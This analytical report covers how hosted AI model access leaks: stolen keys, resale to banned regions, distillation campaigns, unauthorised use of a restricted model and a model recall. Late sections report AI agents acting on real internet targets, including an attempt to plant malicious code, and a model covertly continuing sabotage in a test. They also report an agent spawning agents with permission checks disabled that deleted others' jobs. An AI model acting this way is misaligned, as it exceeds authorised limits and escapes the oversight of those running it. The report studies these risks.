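| French-speaking activist, spring 2026 | Not stated; Anthropic reported it | One month |

None of these accounts describes a victim noticing the theft first, though Sysdig mentioned victims discussing such thefts on social media. Victims may notice more often than the accounts suggest, because a company that spots a strange bill and replaces its key the same day has little reason to publish a report. Published cases probably overrepresent thefts that lasted long enough, or did enough harm, to interest a security team.

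Microsoft noticed Storm-2139 because of the content the thieves generated. Its complaint also lists three people who used the stolen access but did not appear to generate anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. If Microsoft had checked only content, it could have missed these three for as long as the key's owner kept paying.

Cost is an equally unreliable sign of theft. At Sysdig's worst-case rate, three weeks of theft would cost nearly $970,000, which few companies would overlook. The ShinyHunters associates probably used their key much less. An attacker who needs a model for a few hours a day can seriously damage other organisations without making the bill look unusual, especially if the key belongs to a large company.

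### Safeguards and who has to turn them on

| Safeguard | Who has to turn it on | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | The customer; the cloud sets quotas on speed | Caps the bill |
| Unusual-use alert | The customer, for alerts on its own account | Shortens the theft if someone responds |
| Short-lived credentials | The customer | Make a stolen copy expire |
| Retained traffic | The provider for some models; otherwise the customer | Shows what the thief did |

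Quotas apply automatically but don't prevent large losses. In Sysdig's hypothetical example, the victim lost $46,080 in a day without exceeding its quotas. A limit on total spending would protect customers better, but a customer's own service would stop when the thief reached the limit. An insurer that relies on a model to handle claims might therefore prefer a high limit, or none.

An alert doesn't have that drawback, but somebody has to act on it. If the insurer replaced its key three hours into Sysdig's worst case, it would lose $5,760 instead of $46,080. Sysdig explained in 2024 how Bedrock customers could set up such alerts. The smallest companies have the most to gain, since a weekend of stolen usage could ruin them, but they are the least likely to have someone on call.

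Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a theft even if nobody notices it. A key stays valid until someone replaces it, but a temporary token might expire within an hour. In its February 2025 complaint, Microsoft said keys were the default for most Azure services, though it advised customers to switch to its identity system, Entra ID, for software in regular use. Customers therefore have to do extra work to get the safer option. Temporary credentials give less protection if the thief is still inside the customer's systems and can steal new ones. Anthropic found criminals who collected new credentials after victims reset the old ones.

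Stored prompts and answers are most useful for finding out what happened. In February 2025, Microsoft stored all Azure OpenAI prompts and answers for up to 30 days, unless it had exempted the customer. A thief with an exempt customer's key could have made the same images without leaving Microsoft a copy to review. On Bedrock, AWS stores prompts and answers for some models, such as Claude Fable 5.1. For other models, a record exists only if the customer turned on logging before the theft.

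A thief who controls the customer's whole account, not just a key, may be able to change the customer's settings. Records and limits that the cloud controls are safer in that case, but customers with confidential data have often asked the cloud not to keep records.

### Who pays

The account's owner gets the bill. In its complaint, Microsoft doesn't state whether the companies whose keys were stolen had to pay for the images or received refunds. It does claim that the defendants took the value of the service from Microsoft, and it seeks compensation for months of work by its staff and outside lawyers. If Microsoft charged its customers, they and Microsoft both have a claim to part of the loss.

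A cloud that charges the victim in full earns money from the theft, while one that gives a refund absorbs the cost of running the model. Refunds would therefore give clouds a stronger financial reason to detect stolen keys early, but they would also give customers less reason to protect their keys. No refund would cover the harm to the celebrities in Storm-2139's images or the organisations that the activist broke into. They had no contract with the cloud, the developer or the company whose key the thieves used.

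## Do bans on countries and companies survive resale?

Stolen keys also supply a market that resells hosted models to people in countries where the developers refuse to sell them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have restricted sales to China, and Anthropic also turns away Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. To enforce such a ban, a seller has to know where its customers are and who owns them, but a reseller that opens accounts in other names hides both.

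### One model under different rules

Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese entities were seeking OpenAI's models through Azure and Claude through Amazon Bedrock. In spring 2025, Qian's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* found that OpenAI blocked its API in China while Microsoft served business customers from data centres outside the country. Because each company set its own rule, a Chinese company that OpenAI had turned away could get the same model from Microsoft. Google did not offer its Gemini API in China, but people there could apparently reach it through other companies, such as the internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare.

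At that time Anthropic blocked Claude in China but allowed Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad to use it. On 5 September 2025 it closed this gap by barring any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. A Singapore firm 60% owned by a Chinese parent lost access, while one with a 40% Chinese shareholder could keep it. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) confirmed that the company did not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and mentioned no exception for clouds.

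An ownership rule is harder to enforce than a geographic one. A customer's network and billing addresses partly indicate its location, but somebody has to ask about its shareholders or look them up. A company could fill in Anthropic's usage form for Bedrock without mentioning a parent company.

OpenAI's API was still closed to China, Russia and Iran, according to a March 2026 account, and OpenAI warned that it might suspend accounts that used or resold the API from unsupported countries. Microsoft may have tightened its own rule since spring 2025. But Chinese AI companies still used clouds, among other routes, to reach American models, according to a September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns from three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI.

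### Transfer stations

Chinese developers call the usual source of resold access a transfer station. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes it as a server abroad that forwards a user's requests to Anthropic and sends back the answers. The user pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and doesn't need a foreign credit card. An aggregator such as OpenRouter provides much the same service, but openly and under agreements with model developers.

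Buyers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, and companies that use the access internally or build it into their own products. Some buyers resell it on Taobao, China's largest online shopping site. In 2025 the most popular Claude seller there had more than 50,000 transactions. Many sellers had previously topped up game accounts, and one that sold only Claude listed it as jewellery.

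Chinese law requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, which makes transfer stations illegal too. Qian found that small ones mostly escape punishment, but that the risk grows with the size of the business.

Few participants handle every step of the trade. Some merchants collect accounts, the stations pool them and forward requests, and smaller resellers find customers. If Anthropic shuts down one station, the merchants still have accounts to sell and the customers still want Claude, so a replacement can open within hours.

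A typical station charges 1 yuan for tokens that Anthropic sells for $1. At about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the exchange rate implied by Qian's 2025 prices, that is 14% of the official price. Some stations charge 10% or 5%. These discounts are unusual for a black market, where buyers normally pay extra to get round a ban.

Cheap supply is part of the explanation. Merchants exploit free trial credit, unused quotas and discounts meant for companies or universities. They also split a $200 subscription among several customers, since the flat fee can cover far more than $200 worth of tokens at API prices. At 14 cents on the dollar, a seller recovers the $200 once its customers have used about $1,430 worth. Other accounts come from stolen or fraudulent credit cards and cost the seller almost nothing, but Qian could not establish what share these make up.

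A station can also deliver less than the customer ordered. It might send a request for Claude Opus to a cheaper Claude model or a Chinese model and label the answer "Opus". It can increase the number of tokens the customer pays for. Stations that keep switching accounts lose Anthropic's discount for text the model has recently processed, so the customer repeatedly pays the full rate for the same text. An outsider can't easily tell whether these extra charges are a side effect of switching accounts or a way to make money.

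Customers' text may be worth more to the station than their fees. Everything passes through the station's server, and records of coding work make good training data because they contain real engineering problems and solutions that people have checked. Several Chinese developers said that stations offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their profit from these records. Qian said that systematic harvesting and sale of the records is unverified.

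In September 2026, Anthropic reported evidence of such sales. It said the Chinese company SenseTime had trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, and that intermediaries had logged those transcripts while serving their own users. Anthropic is a party to the dispute, but its account fits what the developers had said.

### Audits of what buyers receive

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether "shadow APIs" supply the models they advertise. The paper uses this term for services that sell access using their own credentials, bypass a developer's regional limits and do not disclose where their answers come from.

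The team began with papers from two 2024 AI conferences, where 21 of the 92 projects that used hosted models relied on at least one shadow API. A wider search of published code turned up 17 services used in 187 papers. Most of those papers' authors worked in places such as China. Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the team finished writing.

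Zhang and colleagues examined three of the services closely, testing eight models on each. Their main method was fingerprinting, which puts a set of questions to a service and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 tests (46%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. On two services, "GPT-5" looked most like GLM-4-9B, a much smaller Chinese model. When the team tried the method on known models, it wrongly flagged genuine ones 3% of the time. At that rate, chance would account for about one of the 11 mismatches.

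Careless routing may explain some of the mismatches better than fraud does. In four of the 11, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller would gain little by secretly supplying a better product.

The audit's most quoted result is also hard to attribute to model swapping. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through the three services. Qian cited this drop as evidence of swapping and attributed it to an audit of 17 services. But the team tested only three, and the fingerprint matched Gemini-2.5-flash on all of them. Buyers get bad medical answers whatever the cause, but a changed setting or a fault in how the services passed on requests could also have lowered the scores.

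Safeguards also appeared to differ, with scores for harmful answers sometimes lower and sometimes higher through the services. Under one jailbreaking method, Gemini-2.5-flash's score was 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the services. Under another, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 0.02 to 0.04 on one service. Researchers who test a model's safety through a shadow API may therefore publish results that don't apply to the developer's own service.

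### Anthropic's accusations

Developers routinely make smaller versions of their own models by training them on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. A competitor can use it to copy abilities that would cost much more to develop independently.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One proxy network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds. Anthropic did not say how many of these were among the 24,000.

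Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on a 23 April White House memo describing similar campaigns. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of such a campaign, and by September it had attributed further campaigns to seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
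| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; ran its own resale service |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought transcripts |

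The September totals are much larger, even though Anthropic had announced stronger defences in February. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the February figures cover unstated periods, so the two columns don't give a reliable growth rate. But they make it unlikely that Anthropic's bans had stopped the traffic.

MiniMax ran its service through a shell company that did not disclose the connection. The service sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic inferred that its purpose was to collect training data. If so, customers who thought they were getting around a ban were helping MiniMax compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

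Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded some requests to Claude without telling the customers who made them. A customer who chose Moonshot's Kimi model could get an answer from Claude, and Moonshot kept that answer for training. One request came from someone who was analysing surveillance footage and who Anthropic believed was connected to the Chinese military. Resale had let an American company see material that its owner had probably meant to keep in China.

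### How strong is the attribution?

Anthropic expressed high confidence in its February attributions. It had compared network addresses, technical data attached to requests and the infrastructure behind the accounts, and some other companies had seen the same actors. Data from one campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. This would be good evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic did not publish the records.

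Other accounts support the general claim. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions, and Google documented attempts to extract abilities from Gemini. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six companies. Five were among Anthropic's seven, and the sixth was StepFun. Since Anthropic shares information with the authorities, the government's findings may rest partly on the same evidence.

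The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied the accusations, according to TechRadar. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's industry research institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back China's progress. Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well, so Tian was not a disinterested expert. Anthropic also has an interest, because it campaigns for export controls and cited these attacks as a reason to keep them.

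Lichtenberg (2026) placed the February accusations in a longer debate about where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. Tian's reply addresses the training method but not the charge that the companies used false accounts to get the answers.

The evidence of how much the Chinese companies gained is weaker. The US agencies called distillation the core of those companies' strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Counting exchanges can't measure that role, because millions of exchanges might improve a model greatly or hardly at all.

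Qian accepts that proxies carry some distillation traffic but rejects the idea that a few AI companies built them for that purpose. She describes those companies as customers of a much larger public market. Anthropic reported that the 20,000-account network mixed distillation with unrelated requests, and interpreted this as an attempt to hide the distillation. An ordinary reseller with many customers would produce the same mixture. If Qian is right, most of the network would stay in business even if every one of those AI companies were caught.

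### Why banning accounts one at a time fails

Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The effect of a ban depends on the price of replacement accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. If each account lasted ten days, Alibaba would need about 350 new ones a day. If each cost $30, roughly the top price Qian gives for a stolen iris scan in another black market for identities, replacements would cost about $10,500 a day, or a third of a cent per exchange. That is less than half of what Bedrock charged in 2024 for a thousand-token prompt to Claude 2.

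Anthropic could ban accounts sooner, but even if each lasted one day instead of ten, the cost would still be only 3.5 cents per exchange. It can also be hard to tell which accounts to ban. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account. These were real people's questions, so a classifier looking for thousands of versions of one prompt would have found little.

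Spreading the accounts over several hosts makes bans harder to enforce. A large distillation campaign may still be conspicuous on each host, because each would receive a third of a million similar prompts. But if Anthropic bans the accounts it finds, the traffic can continue through Bedrock or Google. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, some companies' systems switch routes automatically when one is blocked. AWS and Google would then have to identify the same customer separately. If the traffic went to Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, AWS would also have no stored text to search afterwards.

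If Anthropic instead shares the payment details and network addresses behind the banned accounts, AWS and Google can look for matches among their own customers, and one discovery can close accounts with all three companies. The reseller then has to replace its cards, addresses and identities everywhere at once. Information also has to flow back to Anthropic, because AWS knows who pays for a Bedrock account and Anthropic can't read that account's traffic.

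Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, clouds and authorities. By September it was trying to link suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them all together. The US agencies also recommended sharing information with aggregators, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies said how many accounts these efforts had exposed.

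Shared lists can also spread mistakes. A transfer station may send a student's homework and a laboratory's distillation prompts from the same address. A stolen key on the list belongs to a company that has done nothing wrong. If three hosts act on the same wrong match, the wrongly listed customer loses all three services.

The agencies also advised developers who suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' answers so that the answers are less useful for training. This carries a similar risk, because a falsely suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it and would have no reason to appeal.

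### Are leaky bans still worth having?

Resold access is often far cheaper than official access, so the usual defence of a leaky ban, that it raises the price, often fails here. What buyers lose is mostly reliability and confidentiality. A hobbyist may accept that, but a company with trade secrets in its code has good reason not to, and a large Chinese subsidiary abroad may obey the ownership rule anyway. Anthropic's ban therefore probably reduces use most among cautious, law-abiding customers, while the companies Anthropic most wanted to stop sent more than 100 million requests.

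In 2025 an official Claude Pro account, with a way to connect to it, cost about $27 a month on Taobao, compared with $20 from Anthropic. Shared access through a copy of the website cost $9.

Regional rules also let Anthropic act when the content of a request doesn't justify a ban. In May 2026, Anthropic closed accounts that researchers had used to redesign toxins as part of state-supported programmes. Its biology classifier had let most of the work through, because the classifier guards against known biological weapons and the research could have led to medicines. Anthropic could close the accounts without deciding what the researchers intended, because they had broken its rule on supported regions.

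The same rules give such researchers a reason to hide. Anthropic found that one account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer had used Claude to draft a grant application for work at a state-associated laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. If the laboratory had had its own account, Anthropic could have asked about its work and safety procedures. Instead, Anthropic saw a randomly generated email address and a mixture of different customers' requests. Qian argues that monitoring and suspension depend on the developer being able to connect a request to a person, and that a terrorist could use the same resellers as a student.

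Identity checks can harm ordinary people. Since April 2026 Anthropic has asked selected users for a government ID and a live selfie, and by September it was banning flagged accounts that failed to verify. According to Qian, this created demand for real people's identities, which agents look for in poorer countries. Someone who sells a face scan for a few dollars may later find a fraudulent bank account or loan in their name. The checks also missed some users, including Qian, who wrote that she could still use Claude from mainland China without verifying her identity.

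Lifting the ban would let some of these users buy openly, but it wouldn't end the resale market. A student who pays 14% of the official price would have little reason to start paying full price, and Anthropic would still prohibit competitors from copying Claude. Removing the flat-rate bargains and free credits that resellers exploit might do more to raise resale prices, though honest customers would lose those offers too.

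Safeguards on the model changed at least one company's behaviour. Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity abilities but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards interfered. It then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards its employees considered weaker. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which resellers could not obtain by opening ordinary accounts.

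## Does access limited to vetted partners stay limited?

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had chosen, so resellers couldn't get it by opening ordinary accounts. But people outside the programme reportedly began using it on the day Anthropic announced it. In a limited release like this, a developer reserves its most capable model, or a version with fewer safeguards, for approved users. This ought to be the easiest kind of hosted access to control, because the developer has few customers and has approved each one.

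### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with an access programme called Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access to give defenders time to fix security flaws before attackers had a comparable model. In tests, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written working programs to exploit them. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask for such a program in the evening and have it by morning.

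Eleven outside organisations joined at launch: AWS, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 more also received access. Anthropic evidently expected heavy use, because it offered $100 million in usage credits, or roughly $2 million per organisation if shared equally. In August, ai.rud.is reported that the later Mythos 5 was also available only by invitation, through the same programme.

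Anthropic chose the organisations, but it is less clear who vets the people inside them. A bank such as JPMorganChase presumably decides which of its employees and contractors may use the model. The Linux Foundation is a harder case, because many maintainers of the software it supports work for other companies or as volunteers. Anthropic can assess the foundation, but would learn little from that about any volunteer the foundation let in.

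### What Bloomberg reported

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview regularly since 7 April. Its members talked in a private Discord channel, where they gathered information about unreleased AI models. Someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors appeared to have helped them get access. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

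According to The Next Web, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access" through computer systems that an outside vendor uses for its work. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor.

The start date, the regular use and the contractor's role therefore rest on Bloomberg's anonymous sources. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access that day, but not that it had used the model for two weeks. The group's explanation that it was only curious is even harder to check.

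Anthropic's statement also doesn't show what the group did with the model, because someone could use Mythos Preview to find a flaw in a hospital's software without affecting Anthropic's core systems.

The contractor worked for a supplier to Anthropic, and nothing in the account suggests that a Glasswing partner was at fault. Even perfect vetting of the 50 or so partners might not have stopped the group, because Anthropic's suppliers could access the model too.

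### The contractors' API key

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (14 August 2026), summarised by The Next Web, describes a similar incident. Acting on an outside tip in April, Anthropic found that a few contractors had exploited a software flaw to get an API key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work. The contractors worked for data-labelling vendors, the firms that supply Anthropic's human raters.

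The access stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview running without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the entry route the same day. It said that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or broken into its core networks.

The two accounts could describe the same incident.

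| | Bloomberg's report, April | Anthropic's risk report, August |
|---|---|---|
| Who had access | A private online group, apparently with a contractor's help | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Which models | Mythos Preview | Several, including Mythos Preview |
| Through what | A vendor's environment | A vendor's environment |
| How long Mythos Preview was exposed | Since 7 April, according to the group | About two weeks |
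| How Anthropic found out | Not stated | An outside tip in April |

The dates fit well. Two weeks from the 7 April launch ends on 21 April, when Bloomberg published, and a reporter's question could have been the outside tip. But contractors help train models before release, so the two weeks in the risk report may have begun before launch. The accounts also differ on how the people got in, and Anthropic mentioned only contractors, while Bloomberg described a wider group.

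Neither The Next Web, which covered both stories, nor ai.rud.is connects them. The stories may well describe the same incident, but the published evidence doesn't establish that, so what Anthropic confirmed about the key doesn't confirm Bloomberg's account of the group.

### Fifty thousand people with internal access

Those contractors worked on the same human-feedback platforms where Anthropic's biology classifiers had been off since May 2025. By the time Anthropic fixed this in April 2026, roughly 50,000 people had generated about 133 million exchanges there, according to The Next Web. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models as well as rate fixed sets of answers.

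Anthropic admitted that many of the vendors that vetted these people could not have screened out even "CB-1 threat actors", its term for the less sophisticated of the would-be chemical and biological attackers it plans for. It said that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors in red-teaming, which is trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

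Anthropic intended the setting that turned off the classifiers and their logs only for internal use. In effect, its systems treated tens of thousands of outside workers as trusted insiders, although Anthropic had not checked who they were.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the users had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Who produced the transcript | Flagged | Read by staff in the review |
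|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| People doing deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Anyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

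Anthropic thought an attacker could most easily have hidden in a red-teaming job, where malicious transcripts would have looked like red-teaming. The review was weakest there. Staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts that looked like red-teaming. If five of the 378 had come from an attacker, the sample had only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. A reader would then have had to distinguish a real attempt to get dangerous information from the work of someone paid to imitate one.

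Sonnet 5 may also have missed conversations in which a harmless-looking question got a dangerous answer, because it searched only what people typed.

Anthropic was reassured partly because most conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic reasons that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of 2,660 each, or about eight a day for eleven months. A worker could have spread one project over many short conversations. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, separately objects that an attacker stuck on one step might need only one good answer.

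Anthropic's conclusion is still plausible, because very few people want to build such a weapon and most of these workers were just doing a job. Those reasons support the conclusion more strongly than the review does, since the review could have missed the rare person who did want to build one.

Anthropic also corrected its previous risk report, from February, which had rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low without considering the feedback platforms. It now rates the February risk as low, and considers it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi concluded that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, there would be a good chance that the person had found a route where the classifiers weren't running.

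So far, outsiders have had to rely on Anthropic's own account. Since 29 April, Anthropic has authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, to request an external review of the company's risk reports. The trust had not requested one when the August report came out.

### When the model acts on its own

A developer approves an organisation, but the people who use the model may be that organisation's employees, its contractors or anyone they help. The user may also be a program, such as an AI agent, which can send thousands of requests and take actions that no person at the organisation has approved. Checking staff more carefully therefore addresses only part of the problem.

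The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had this kind of trouble in July 2026. Its tests used Mythos 5 with the normal safeguards removed and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity classifiers turned off, so both developers were relying on AISI, an approved outside tester, to contain a less restricted model.

AISI ran one exercise 122 times and deliberately gave the models internet access. According to ai.rud.is, a model acted against real targets on the internet in ten of those runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious one, an agent tried to add hidden malicious code to a public software project. These totals don't show which model was more likely to misbehave, because ai.rud.is doesn't give the number of runs for each.

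AISI is about as trustworthy as a partner can be. Vetting it more thoroughly would not have prevented these actions, although stricter limits on the models' internet access might have. When Anthropic published its risk report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts and depended on AISI's account of what its model had done.

Earlier AISI tests suggest that a partner's staff might not notice if something went wrong, even if they were watching the model. In the tests, which the Institute for Security and Technology summarises in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, researchers gave Mythos Preview a task in which sabotage was already under way. It continued the sabotage twice as often as earlier models had, usually covertly. The situation was artificial, and the results don't show that the model would start sabotaging a partner's work unprompted.

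Anthropic has had similar difficulties internally. An employee whose AI use the company did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on computers holding very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other computing jobs. People discovered the unmonitored agents only because the jobs had disappeared.

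Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The employee was authorised to use the model, but nobody had decided to give the second set of agents that much freedom. A Glasswing partner that lets agents search its software for flaws could make the same mistake, and Anthropic would be even less likely to see it.

### Does it matter if nobody found serious harm?

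Defenders of limited release can reasonably point out that no serious harm came to light in either April account or on the feedback platforms. The people who misused the API key did not get the weights, so Anthropic could end their access completely. A public release would also have reached far more people than a few contractors or even a Discord group. The Next Web concluded that the unauthorised access weakened the case for Glasswing but did not entirely defeat it.

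Anthropic's response to the stolen key took 90 minutes, but it came after weeks of exposure, possibly three, and only after a tip from outside. A small programme may be quick to repair once somebody finds the fault, but that helps little if nobody is looking in the right place. The feedback platforms were not small, and their fault lasted eleven months.

The contractors could also have done harm that is hard to detect. thezvi thought it unlikely that they had used the key for biological weapons, and was much more worried about distillation. An automated program making about 700 requests a day could have collected 10,000 transcripts from Mythos Preview in two weeks. That is roughly the minimum Anthropic gives for a successful distillation attack. According to thezvi, Anthropic checked the logs to confirm that the biological risk was low, but that check doesn't rule out distillation. Anthropic's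 later 30-day storage rule for Mythos-class models should make such checks easier.

How much a leak matters also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. According to a post on ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, is as capable as Mythos 5, but the post gives no test results to support the comparison. If the claim is right, attackers would gain less from a leak of Mythos 5, but restricting it would also protect people less.

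## Who can cut off access, and how quickly?

Anthropic ran the service itself and contained the misuse of its contractors' API key within 90 minutes of learning about it. Cutting off access takes more coordination when another company runs the model, and does more damage when many organisations depend on that model.

Access can end at six levels: an end user, a key, an account, an app, a region or a whole model. Narrower cut-offs do less damage but require more information. Blocking one person in an app requires identifying them, whereas a company can withdraw a model from everyone without knowing who uses it. A company that can't identify the users it wants to block may therefore cut off far more people than it needs to, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

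### Who can act alone

The company that runs a service can usually cut off access on its own, while a developer that sells through another company's service may have to ask that company to do it. The table shows who could cut off access on each route in the second half of 2026, inferred from who operated the route.

| Route | One end user of an app | A customer's account | A model, for everyone |
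|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from the developer | Operator; also the developer, if it receives a user code | Developer | Developer |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Operator; also Anthropic, if it receives a user code | Anthropic or AWS | Anthropic or AWS |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Operator | Anthropic or Microsoft | Anthropic or Microsoft |
| Claude on Bedrock | Operator | AWS; Anthropic must ask | AWS; Anthropic must ask |
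| Claude on Google's Agent Platform | Operator | Google; Anthropic must ask | Google; Anthropic must ask |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Operator | Microsoft; OpenAI must ask | Microsoft; OpenAI must ask |

Anthropic runs the model for two of the services that cloud companies sell, Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Microsoft Foundry. AWS said it handles log-ins for its service, and Microsoft supplies the address to which Foundry customers send requests, so each cloud company could presumably cut off customers' access too.

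However a customer reaches a model, the customer can disable its own API key, and an app's operator can remove the model from the app. When GitHub (2026) added Claude Fable 5 to Copilot, its coding assistant with models from several developers, it left the model off for business customers until their administrators enabled it. A developer and a host can also block access in different regions. Microsoft kept offering OpenAI's models to Chinese businesses after OpenAI had blocked its own API in China.

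AWS may suspend Bedrock customers that break its terms or don't answer its questions. Anthropic also has the right to suspend Bedrock customers, but its agreement with AWS is private, so outsiders can't tell whether AWS must suspend a customer at Anthropic's request, or how soon.

### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best test of withdrawing a whole model came three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon told US officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and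 gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models.

The written order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It covered only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

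Sorting users by nationality would have been especially hard when they reached the models indirectly. A bank may know its employees' nationalities, but Anthropic would have had to trust the bank's answer, and for Bedrock customers, Anthropic would also have needed AWS to act on that answer. Many consumer apps never ask users their nationality.

Anthropic posted its notice for Claude.ai and its API at 8:50 pm that evening, according to *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) on IsDown, a website that tracks other companies' status notices. AWS posted its notice, which covered every region, at 9:26 pm, according to *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) on Pingoru, a similar site. Axios reported that users had lost Fable by about 10 pm.

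Direct and Bedrock access therefore seem to have ended on the same evening, within about five hours of the order. It is less certain that they ended at the same moment, because AWS may have disabled the models 36 minutes later, or only written about it later. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reported that Bedrock, Foundry and Copilot all lost Fable at once. The notices are consistent with that but don't confirm it.

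Some customers further down the chain heard much later. Netlify, a web hosting company with its own model gateway, reported at 4:25 am on Saturday that requests to Fable were failing, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). That was more than seven hours after Anthropic's notice. Netlify marked the incident resolved two days later, although Fable was still unavailable.

*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, ties the 90-minute deadline to the written order rather than the earlier call. Anthropic seems to have missed the deadline either way. Even so, withdrawing the models took a few hours, less time than the argument over whether to do it, which had lasted most of a day.

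AWS also had little reason to resist. Amazon itself had raised the alarm, and the government's letter to Anthropic threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald. Cutting off access might have taken much longer if the host had doubted the danger or the developer had made its request without a government order.

### The legal basis

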